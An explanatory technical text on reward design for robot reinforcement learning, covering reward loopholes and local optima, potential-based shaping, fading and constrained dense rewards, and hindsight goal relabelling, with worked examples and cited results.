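The arm that held the brick instead of stacking it was in a local optimum. Holding the brick yielded at most 37.5 per episode, while a competent arm could get more than 100 by stacking it. If stacking had instead ended the episode with a single reward of 1, holding the brick for five more steps would have yielded more than stacking it. Even a perfectly skilled arm would then have kept holding the brick, which would be a hack rather than a local optimum.

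*Scalable Multi-Human Cooperative Manipulation via Commander-Executor Coordination* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated human characters learning to walk to an object and carry it. Some characters stayed near the object without starting to carry it because they kept collecting the reward for walking. A bonus of 1 for starting the next phase was not enough to prevent this. The researchers then ended any episode in which a character had made less than 0.2 m of progress, which cut off the walking reward.

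Another fix is to make the next stage more rewarding. For a robot hand that learns to approach and grasp objects, *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) sets the reward for moving on to the grasp above the highest reward available while approaching. But the comparison has to cover all the remaining steps. If staying in the earlier stage gives a reward of 1 per step, a single bonus of 1.5 outweighs one step but not 40, unless the later stage also keeps giving rewards.

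A robot can also get stuck at one stage of a task because the reward for that stage levels off too early. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write the reward code for a simulated arm that plugs a charger into a socket. With one version, the arm picked up the charger, lined it up almost perfectly, and held it in front of the socket until the episode ended. The reward term for closeness to the socket had levelled off at just over 0.7 by step 14 of 200. Pushing the charger in would have added a bonus of 10, but the grasp term alone gave 1 per step. Hovering for 11 more steps would therefore have been worth more than the bonus if success ended the episode; otherwise, hovering was a local optimum.

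Lee and colleagues' system watches videos of the trained robot and has the language model revise the reward. One revision for the charger added a term that rises steeply within the last centimetre. On its own, a steep term gives almost no signal further away. Another version of the reward used $e^{-200d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the socket in metres. At 5 cm this is only 0.00005, and the arm turned the charger to the right angle in mid-air without carrying it to the socket. Changing the exponent to $-20d$ raises the value at 5 cm to 0.37, so the reward reflects progress from further away.

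Lee and colleagues could not repair every such conflict. In a task where a humanoid must catch a basketball and throw it into a hoop, they consistently found that the rewards for catching discouraged the robot from exploring throws.

### Payments that the robot can collect repeatedly

Suppose the cube task gives a reward of 0.25 each time the fingers close on the cube and 1 for placing it. A robot that grasps and releases the cube every four steps earns the grasping reward 12 times in a 50-step episode, for a total of 3. A robot that grasps the cube once and places it earns 1.25. Repeatedly grasping and releasing the cube is a reward hack because it earns more than completing the task.

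Rewarding the robot for being in a good position at every step can cause a less obvious problem. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with 35 joints to carry a large ball into a box and to lift a model of a person from a bed into a wheelchair. At first, they rewarded accurate placement at every step. The robot rushed to the goal to collect the reward for longer, and placed the load less accurately.

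For illustration, take an episode of 300 steps and a placement score $u$ between 0 and 1. A careful robot that arrives at step 150 and scores 0.9 from then on collects 135. One that rushes, arrives at step 100 and scores 0.7 collects 140. Miller and colleagues replaced the payment $u_t$ with its change, $u_t - u_{t-1}$. Over an episode these changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - u_{t-1}) = u_T - u_0,$$

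so only the final score and the starting score matter. If both robots start from 0, the careful one now earns 0.9 and the other 0.7. With discounting, the sum no longer cancels exactly. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which uses progress estimates from a learned model, shows that a robot then still gains a little by lingering in states of high progress, and corrects for this with a potential-based reward.

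The reward for returning to a resting posture after the placement created another loophole. The humanoid could have pushed the load aside on its way back and still collected this reward. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that falls towards zero when the load is away from its goal.

### Measurements that differ from the intent

Flipping the brick is a hack because the arm received the grasp reward without grasping anything. It is also a local optimum, since stacking would have given four times as much reward per step. More exploration might eventually have led the arm to stack, but measuring the height at a different point on the brick removes the loophole directly.

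Some designers close such loopholes in advance. *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026) trains a robot hand to drop pellets from its grasp until the desired number remains between its fingertips. If the reward depended only on the count, the hand could earn it by rolling pellets on top of the fingertips or clamping them at the sides. The hand therefore receives the reward only if the count is right and every contact is on the front of the fingertip.

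The most common measurement, the distance from the object to its goal, does not capture how the object gets there. Miller and colleagues first trained their humanoid with a reward for moving its hands towards the load and the load towards the goal. It pushed the 50 cm wide ball behind itself with one hand and did not lift it in any of five training runs. In the harder of the two tasks with the model of a person, only one of five runs succeeded. In the other four, the humanoid carried the model upside down by the ankles once, launched it into the air twice, and flipped it through a full turn once.

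Part of the remedy was to observe and reward the distances from eight points on the robot's body to the load, instead of just the hands. The humanoid then hugged the ball with both arms and lifted it, but it still threw it towards the goal. Miller and colleagues next multiplied the reward for transport by

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-d_0)/k}},$$

where $d$ is the largest of the chosen distances between robot and load, $d_0$ is a limit (0.5 m for the ball), and $k$ sets how sharply the factor changes. While the robot keeps the ball close, $\sigma$ is near 1. Once it throws the ball, $\sigma$ falls towards 0 and the transport reward disappears. With this change, the robot held on to the ball and carried it.

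The robot then walked the ball into the side of the raised box. The shortest line to the goal ran through the wall of the box, and going over the top would first have increased the distance. This was a local optimum rather than a hack, because a ball inside the box would have earned more reward. Miller and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding progress along a rough path that led up and over the wall. The robot followed this path closely early in training and later departed from it, but could still finish the task. The model of a person needed a similar path.

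Lee and colleagues describe a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to its destination. It threw the package instead when trained with a reward written by Eureka, an earlier system that revises reward code using only numerical statistics. The throw also passed the benchmark's check, which depends only on where the package ends up.

Rewards learned from data can have the same flaw. When *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed the test for a firm grasp from its learned reward, the robot often carried an empty gripper to the target.

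### Penalties that deter contact

Designers also subtract reward for collisions, excessive force or movement in the wrong direction. Suppose that placing the cube earns 1 and each bump subtracts 0.1. An arm early in training that bumps something 15 times per attempt and succeeds once in ten attempts averages −1.4, so it does better by staying away from the cube and earning 0. A skilled arm that always succeeds with two bumps would earn 0.8, so staying away is only a local optimum. If even a skilled arm could not avoid 12 bumps, it would earn −0.2, and staying away would be the best policy under this reward.

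An experiment in *Trajectory First* (2025) tells these two situations apart. The researchers deliberately raised the collision penalties in a robot's button-pressing task. Domino, an existing algorithm that trains several different policies for the same task, then produced policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero. Under the same penalties, the paper's own method first searched for promising movements and began training from those. All of its policies pressed the button and had much higher returns. These higher returns show that the reward still favoured pressing the button, so Domino's policies had settled in a local optimum.

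In experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the arms that learned not to touch the box were probably stuck in a local optimum. A competent push would have reduced the box's distance to the target and so earned more reward than leaving the box alone.

The right size for a penalty is hard to guess. Nagpal and colleagues also tried to make their arm move along one axis at a time by giving it a constant penalty for each axis on which it was away from the target. At first these penalties were so large that the arm avoided moving vertically, and the researchers had to divide them by ten. The distance penalties that sped up training worked best after the researchers multiplied their weights by ten.

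### What dense rewards can achieve

Despite these failures, the Lego arm learned a task with the full composite reward that it could not learn with the binary reward. Tests of the three weaker versions with the same learning algorithm show that the intermediate rewards were responsible for this success. However, the designers had to discover the loopholes by watching trained arms exploit them. They also relied on the simulator for the exact positions of the bricks, which a real robot would need extra equipment to measure.

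Lee and colleagues trained a simulated arm on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, using soft actor-critic for 50 million steps per run. The average success rate was 74 per cent with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 17 per cent with a binary reward. Dense rewards that language models wrote and revised over five rounds reached 87 to 90 per cent, so some of the remaining failures with the hand-written rewards were probably due to their design. On four longer tasks with a humanoid, the average success rate with hand-written rewards was only 8 per cent.

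The corrected rewards in *Into My Arms* are also dense and hand-written. With them, the humanoid learned to carry the ball in about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, and it transferred the model of a person in much the same way in every run. The terms that guide reaching and carrying make up only about 5 to 10 per cent of the total return, so the robot gains little by collecting them without finishing the task. However, Miller and colleagues also changed what the robot observes, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

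These comparisons all test a dense reward against either a worse dense reward or a binary reward with no other help. Andrychowicz and colleagues combined the binary reward with relabelled goals, and on their three tasks it did better than every distance reward they tried.

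## Shaping that keeps the best policy, and shaping that fades out

Miller and colleagues closed a loophole in their dense reward by rewarding the change in a placement score instead of the score itself. Potential-based shaping extends this idea to any measure of progress, with a correction for discounting, and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Other methods let the dense reward distort the task, but only for a limited time or under certain conditions.

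### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start from a function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. The designer chooses it so that states closer to success have higher potentials. The task reward stays as it is, and each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ earns an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

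Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the robot cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

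The same result follows for action values. In the original task, the optimal values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

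This is the equation for the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The optimal action values of the shaped task are therefore the old ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change. The action values of any fixed policy also shift by $-\Phi(s)$, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who adds any other kind of reward for transitions, knowing nothing about how the task behaves, risks making a worse policy optimal.

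Their theorem explained a failure from the year before. Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to movement along a row of positions. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward and a step back then total 1, and the cyclist can repeat them for ever. If the bonus is a difference in potential, the step back also subtracts 3, and the two steps total −2.

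### The cube with a potential

The three-term dense reward for the cube can serve as the potential Φ, which is then 0.33 at the start, 2.09 when the arm has lifted the cube and 2.80 when it holds the cube above the mark. If Φ is 0 whenever an episode ends, the task reward is the binary one and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
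| Arm never moves | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Arm lifts and lowers the cube until time runs out | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Arm holds the cube above the mark until time runs out | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Arm places the cube at step 40 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| Arm places the cube at step 20 | 0.82 | −0.33 | 0.49 |

A single step can still earn a large reward. Lifting the cube in one step raises Φ from 1.09 to 2.09 and earns 0.98, but lowering it again loses 1.01. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the theorem allows positive rewards along a loop. It only ensures that going round the loop cannot raise the total. Hovering above the mark, which earned 2.80 per step under the dense reward, now loses 0.028 per step and another 2.80 when time runs out.

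The final placing step earns 1 for success but loses 2.80 in potential, a total of −1.80, while another step of hovering loses only 0.028. Until the value function reflects the loss at the time limit, it will assign a higher value to waiting than to placing the cube. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that avoids this. If the value estimates start at zero and only success earns a task reward, the potential should lie between zero and the reward for success. Dividing the cube's potential by three brings its maximum to 0.93, and the placing step then earns 0.07.

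### Time limits and failed episodes

Robots train in finite episodes, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish by itself. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the shaped return then depends on the final state, which depends on the policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit.

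The loophole in the cube task would return if the designer overlooked the time limit. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 0 on success but leaves it at 2.80 for an arm still hovering when time runs out at step 50. Hovering then earns a return of 0.61 × 2.80 − 0.33, or about 1.36, which is four times the return from placing the cube at step 40.

However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that when success is the only task reward, setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode gives all failed episodes the same return. An arm that drops the cube beside the mark gets the same return as one that never moves. GRPO therefore learns no more from a group of failures with this shaping than without it, provided it discounts the rewards in the same way.

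The policy gradient has the same limitation. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy under the task reward, its shaped return is $J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$. The two returns differ by a constant, so their exact gradients are the same. Where the binary reward leaves a plateau, the potential-shaped return has one too. This limitation comes with the guarantee that shaping keeps the best policy, because a reward that gives failures different total returns can also change which policy is best.

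Potential-based shaping can nevertheless help algorithms that learn from individual steps. In an off-policy method, for example, a step towards the cube can raise an action's estimated value long before any episode succeeds. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that keep a table of action values, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The potential is then a first guess at each state's value. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks.

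The guess also stops helping if the robot keeps failing, because the critic eventually learns the value $-\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$, and its estimates no longer distinguish between actions. The potential has to lead the robot to a success before then.

### When the potential misleads

The best possible first guess is the optimal value function, $\Phi = V^*$. Optimal actions then earn a shaped reward of exactly zero on average and all others earn less, so the robot would only have to look one step ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated $V^*$ in a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. Their potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, which they calculated by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. For a version with flags to collect in order, they based the potential on how many flags the agent already had. Both potentials shortened learning considerably.

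Even a perfect potential can fail to help, though. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent $\Phi = V^*$ in a 25 by 25 grid. It quickly learned good routes when its action values started at 0, but did not learn them within 100,000 steps when the values started at 1 or −1. In their analysis, the first update raises an action's value only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting value. If that threshold is too high, the first update lowers the value of even the best actions, and the agent has to try everything. If it is too low, the agent may settle on a mediocre action it tried early.

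The threshold matters because shaping can reward the wrong small movements. Let Φ be minus the distance $d$ from the cube to the mark, in metres. A cube that does not move earns

$$\gamma(-d) - (-d) = (1-\gamma)\,d$$

per step, which is 0.003 at a distance of 30 cm. In an endless episode these payments add up to 0.30, exactly what the robot would collect by bringing the cube to the mark. Standing still therefore gains nothing over finishing, which also earns the task reward. In the first few updates, however, doing nothing has a small positive reward. So does retreating, as long as the cube moves away by less than about 3 mm per step.

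A positive potential has the opposite flaw, because small improvements lose reward. When the cube's potential is 2.09, a step has to raise it by at least 0.021 to earn any reward. The arm would have to move the lifted cube about 2 cm closer to the mark in one step, which is roughly half a metre per second at 25 steps per second. If it moves the cube more slowly, it loses reward at first, though less than it would by standing still.

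Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the shaped reward by the same amount on every step that doesn't end the episode. In a task where a car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the shift their theory recommends gave the best policies. But a large shift also changes the reward for ending an episode. In one version of their grid, the shifted potentials were strongly negative, so ending an episode earned a large reward even when time ran out, and in some runs the agent kept returning to a square where that had once happened.

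A potential can also guide exploration in the wrong direction. For the humanoid that walked a ball into the side of a box, the negative straight-line distance to the goal would be a valid potential, and the best policy would still lift the ball over the wall. But lifting the ball would reduce the potential at first, so the shaping would discourage the movements the robot needed to discover.

### Potentials that change during training

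A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by using a progress model that learns from new attempts. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation survives if each step uses the potential in force when the robot leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

The arrival term of one step then cancels the departure term of the next step, and the sum is again $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ plus an end term that the designer must control.

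A replay buffer complicates shaping with a changing potential. Suppose an update raises the potential of a hovering arm from 2.0 to 2.5. The step that spans the update earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2.5 − 2.0, or 0.475, although the arm has not moved. This is harmless because the next step starts from 2.5. But if the program recomputes only the arrival terms in the buffer and keeps the old departure terms, every stored step of hovering earns 0.475, and the critic learns to overvalue hovering. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recomputing both terms with the current potential. Recomputing both is sound at any given moment, but the critic's targets shift with each update to the potential, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning remains stable.

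If the potential depends on the robot's current value estimates or the contents of its buffer, these become part of the state, and the guarantee applies to this larger problem rather than the original task. Bahrpeyma warns that an optimal policy for the larger problem may not be optimal for the original one.

### A potential on a real arm

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, used potential-based shaping to train a seven-jointed Franka arm. Their system uses camera images to track points on the gripper and the objects. A language model writes a short program that turns their positions into a potential, and a numerical search tunes the program's constants. Five demonstrations per task are enough to fit the program, which should give a potential that rises during a demonstration and seldom produces a negative shaping reward.

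Xu and colleagues were concerned that an arm which lifts an object and drops it at the last moment receives nearly the same return as one that never grasped it. They therefore divided the potential into levels and recorded the highest level $m$ reached so far in the episode. A second potential, $\Psi(m)$, adds a fixed bonus for each level, so the robot does not lose the bonuses if it drops the object. The full reward is

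$$r_t + \gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) + \gamma\Psi(m_{t+1}) - \Psi(m_t),$$

where $\phi$ is the potential from the program. Once $m$ counts as part of the state, the added terms have the form that the theorem requires.

Milestones still involve a trade-off between the guarantee and the ranking of failures. If $\Psi$ returns to zero at the end of an episode, the bonuses cancel, and dropping the object again has the same return as never grasping it. If the robot keeps the bonuses at the time limit, the two failures have different returns, but the theorem no longer applies. When the theorem does apply, milestones can help only by improving the value estimates along the way.

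In the real-arm experiments, an off-policy algorithm called RLPD started from five demonstrations of inserting a peg, five of opening a box, and 20 of unscrewing a light bulb and putting it on the table. Xu and colleagues compared their reward with a binary success signal and with ReWiND, a model that learns to estimate progress from robot videos. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

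| Task | Training time | Binary | ReWiND | Potential with milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| | 40 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| | 60 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| | 40 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| | 60 min | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew bulb | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 40 min | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The same reward program also worked unchanged on variants of the box task. After 30 minutes of training, the arm opened two unfamiliar boxes in 18 and 17 of 20 trials, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 with the camera moved by about 45 degrees. With the binary reward, it never succeeded on any variant.

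The results show that dense guidance can save a lot of time on a real robot, even when training starts from demonstrations. They provide less evidence about the potential-based form itself, because ReWiND and the new reward differ in how they measure progress as well as in how they reward it.

### Fading the dense reward out

A designer can also use an ordinary dense reward and reduce its weight during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, in which only the task reward counts by the end of training.

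Fading out the dense reward leaves the correct objective at the end of training, but the reward may favour the wrong behaviour before then. Suppose the cube reward is the binary reward plus $w$ times the dense one, and the arm is holding the cube above the mark with 35 steps left. Ignoring discounting, hovering until time runs out earns $35 \times 2.80\,w = 98w$, while placing the cube in the next step earns $1 + 2w$. Hovering earns more until $w$ falls below 1/96, which happens 99 per cent of the way through training if $w$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.

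Once the dense reward has faded out, an arm that has only ever hovered never receives the binary reward that remains. Fading out the dense reward is therefore safe only if the arm already succeeds some of the time by the time that reward becomes weak.

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested fading out the shaping reward under these favourable conditions. Pretrained VLAs were fine-tuned on ten long LIBERO tasks, each with several subtasks. A small network estimates progress on the current subtask and when it is complete. It can supply a reward for each completed subtask or a *process-level* reward for continuous progress.

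The work also changes how PPO assigns credit. PPO evaluates an action using a weighted sum of the prediction errors that follow it, which are the differences between what happened at each later step and what the value function predicted. If the robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, the negative error from the failure counts against the actions in the first three. Zhang and colleagues' optimiser, SAPO, reduces the weight of errors carried back from a failed subtask to an earlier one. For example, a boundary factor of 0.2 cuts a weight of 0.6 to 0.12.

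To compare the rewards, they started from a deliberately weak policy trained on fewer demonstrations. The success rates after training were as follows.

| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Binary plus subtask rewards | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Binary plus process-level rewards | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Binary plus process-level rewards that fade out | not reported | 89.6% |

Under SAPO, the subtask rewards did slightly better than the process-level rewards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that denser rewards are not always better. They argue that process-level rewards speed up early learning but later lead the policy to favour local gains over finishing the task. They therefore reduced the weight of these rewards linearly during training.

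These differences could easily be due to chance. The study runs 50 trials per task on LIBERO, so 89.4 and 89.0 per cent differ by two trials in 500, and the fade gained three trials. Under ordinary PPO the order was reversed, with process-level rewards ahead by eight trials. Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect, adding 9.6 percentage points with the binary reward alone. The ablation therefore gives good evidence that the new way of assigning credit helps, but hardly any that the fade does.

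### Starting sparse and adding the dense reward later

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, recommend the opposite order. They took the idea from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents first train on the binary reward alone. After one, two or three twelfths of the training period, the program adds a potential-based reward with

$$\Phi(s) = D - \lVert s - g\rVert,$$

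where $g$ is the goal and $D$ is the largest possible distance. Because the added reward has the potential-based form, the switch should leave the best policy unchanged.

In one of their tasks, a simulated UR5 arm has to reach a randomly placed target but does not grasp anything. It learned from scratch with soft actor-critic. Park and colleagues ran each schedule at least six times and report these average scores.

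| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| Binary only | 0 |
| Dense throughout | 64 |
| Binary, then dense from 1/12 of training | 66 |
| Binary, then dense from 2/12 | 66 |
| Binary, then dense from 3/12 | 94 |
| Dense, then binary from 1/12, 2/12 or 3/12 | 0 |

Comparing the first two rows gives direct evidence that potential-based shaping can help an off-policy learner succeed when a binary reward alone is not enough. The evidence for waiting to switch is weaker. Only the latest switch helped the arm, while the middle switch was the best in a pole-balancing task and by far the worst in a simulated moon landing. Because the best time varies by task, a designer who does not know it may gain nothing.

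It is also unclear why waiting helped. Park and colleagues suggest that the switch leads to *wide minima*, weight settings at which small changes hardly affect the loss. But on the reaching task, the schedules that scored 0 had wider minima than the best schedule, so width alone cannot explain the result. Another possibility is that the first phase fills the replay buffer with varied movements, because without any task reward, little opposes the randomness that soft actor-critic encourages. A dense reward from the start would pull the arm towards the target before it had tried much else.

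The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the binary phase serves a different purpose in each. Park's arm hardly ever reached the target by accident, so its early binary phase was in effect a period without rewards. For Zhang's robots, the binary phase comes at the end, when most attempts succeed and the outcome of an episode is very informative. Zhang's robots also started from demonstrations, so they had less need for a period of free exploration.

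Park's dense reward is potential-based, so it preserves the optimal policy and in principle can stay in place. Zhang and colleagues' reward for progress lacks that guarantee and may conflict with the task if it isn't removed.

Park also tested the reverse order, but removed the dense reward abruptly, after a quarter of training at the latest, when the arm had probably not yet learned to reach reliably. That result therefore does not count against a late fade. Zhang and colleagues lowered their dense reward gradually, over a run in which the policy was already succeeding. This difference in settings can explain the opposite advice, but neither study varied the starting policy while holding the task and algorithm fixed. A robot learning from scratch might benefit from both changes, starting with free exploration, then adding the dense reward and finally switching to the binary reward.

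### Accepting the dense reward on a condition

Schedules require the designer to guess when the dense reward stops being useful. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, let the success rate decide instead. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), trains two policies at once. The *heuristic policy* $\pi_H$ learns only from the dense reward. The main policy $\pi$ learns from both rewards under a constraint:

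$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H),$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the task reward and $H$ is the return under the dense reward.

To enforce the constraint, the program trains the main policy on $(1+\alpha)\,r + h$, where $r$ is the task reward, $h$ is the dense reward and $\alpha \ge 0$ is an adjustable weight. After each round it updates the weight by

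$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. If the heuristic policy places the cube in 60 per cent of attempts and the main policy in 40 per cent, $\alpha$ rises and success counts for more. Once the main policy is ahead, $\alpha$ falls again and the dense reward regains influence. Each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no more experience than ordinary PPO.

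Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, most of them manipulation with two robot hands, using the dense rewards that came with the benchmarks. A HEPO run had a 62 per cent probability of beating a run trained on the dense reward alone. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight did slightly worse than using the dense reward alone.

Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, which is a reason not to rely on the theorem for practical results. However, the test was a hard one for potentials because it used the benchmark's dense rewards as the potentials. The designers wrote those rewards to be summed over an episode, not to estimate a state's value, so a purpose-built potential might have done better.

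HEPO's advantage was larger with poor dense rewards. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. Two of them made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Scores were scaled so that 1 is the performance with the benchmark's own reward, then averaged without the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. With the students' rewards, PPO scored 0.44, HEPO 0.94, and potential-based shaping 0. HEPO did clearly better than PPO with nine of the twelve rewards.

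The constraint is easy to meet if its reference policy performs poorly. An earlier method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, required the main policy to do at least as well as one trained on the task reward alone. When Lee, Hong and Agrawal used that reference policy in HEPO, performance dropped, sometimes below that of a policy trained only on the dense reward. With a binary task reward, a policy trained on it alone may never succeed, and then every policy meets the constraint.

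HEPO has the same weakness if the dense reward leads its heuristic policy to fail every time. Suppose the heuristic policy learns to hold the cube above the mark and never places it. Its success rate is zero, so a main policy that also hovers satisfies the constraint, and nothing raises $\alpha$. HEPO can stop a dense reward from making a partly successful robot worse, but it cannot help a robot that has never succeeded to do so for the first time.

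## Learning from failed attempts: relabelled goals, novelty bonuses and auxiliary tasks

Every form of shaping relies on a designer's dense reward to produce the first success. A robot can also learn from failed attempts. If an arm pushes a cube to the wrong place, the attempt is still an example of how to push a cube to that place. An arm that only touches the cube has come closer to grasping it than one that never reaches it.

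### Relabelling a failed push

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, relabels failed attempts as successes at other goals. It needs a *goal-conditioned* policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and critic $Q(s,a,g)$, which both take the goal $g$ as an extra input. It also needs a rule for which goal a given state achieves. For the cube, that goal is the cube's position. The reward is 0 when the cube is within the tolerance of the goal and −1 otherwise.

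Suppose the cube starts at (10, 0) on an open table, measured in centimetres, and the goal is (40, 0). The arm strikes the cube off-centre at step 12, and after step 15 the cube lies at (22, 8), almost 20 cm from the goal. It stays there for the rest of the 50 steps, so every reward is −1. The program stores each step in the replay buffer with the original goal. It then stores a second copy with (22, 8) as the goal and recomputes the reward using the usual tolerance of 2.5 cm.

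| Step | Cube before | Cube after | Reward for goal (40, 0) | Reward for goal (22, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | (10, 0) | (13, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 14 | (16, 4) | (19, 6) | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | (19, 6) | (22, 8) | −1 | 0 |
| 30 | (22, 8) | (22, 8) | −1 | 0 |

The substitution is sound because the goal influences which actions the policy chooses but not how those actions move the cube. However, the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, because a policy aiming for (22, 8) might never have chosen these actions. The second copy would therefore not be valid training data for an on-policy algorithm such as PPO.

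During training, the program draws random steps from the buffer, with original and substitute goals mixed, and moves the critic towards

$$y = r' + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s', g'), g'),$$

where $g'$ is the stored goal and $r'$ the reward for that goal. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the action that struck the cube at step 12 has a return of about −2.9 for the goal (22, 8), since three rewards of −1 come before the zeros. Leaving the cube alone for good would return −50. For the original goal, the critic has seen nothing but failure and puts every action near −50. The relabelled copy therefore gives the critic its first evidence that some pushes are better than others, and the actor can follow it.

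Because the goal is an input to the network, what the arm learns about (22, 8) partly carries over to nearby goals. As the arm pushes further and straighter, the substitute goals spread out across the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. In *Competitive Experience Replay*, Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019) point out its assumption that practice on whatever goals the robot happens to achieve will generalise to the goals of the actual task.

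### The 2017 experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG with a binary reward to train a simulated robot arm on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks. DDPG solved none of the three tasks on its own, but it solved all of them almost perfectly with goal relabelling. With a bonus for rarely visited states instead of relabelling, it made some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks.

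They also compared ways of choosing the substitute goals. The simplest uses the final state of the episode, as in the example above. For each step, the best strategy, called *future*, picks $k$ random states from later in the same episode. For the step when the arm struck the cube, the substitutes might be (16, 4) and (22, 8). This strategy worked best with $k$ equal to 4 or 8, and it was the only one that solved the sliding task almost perfectly. With $k = 4$, four-fifths of the stored steps have a substitute goal. Above 8, performance fell because too few of the stored steps still had their original goals. Substitutes drawn at random from all of training worked worst, probably because few of them were related to what the arm had just done.

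Relabelling helped even when the target was the same in every episode. However, the arm learned faster when the target varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

They then ran the simulated pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, without any training on the arm itself. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because the policy had been trained on the simulator's exact positions and failed when the estimates were slightly off. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. This is a small sample, since a policy that works 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20.

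### When the object never moves

If the arm misses the cube, the cube stays at (10, 0), so every substitute goal is also (10, 0). The recomputed reward is then 0 at every step, whatever the arm did. The critic learns that all actions are equally good, which gives the policy no more guidance than learning that they are all equally bad.
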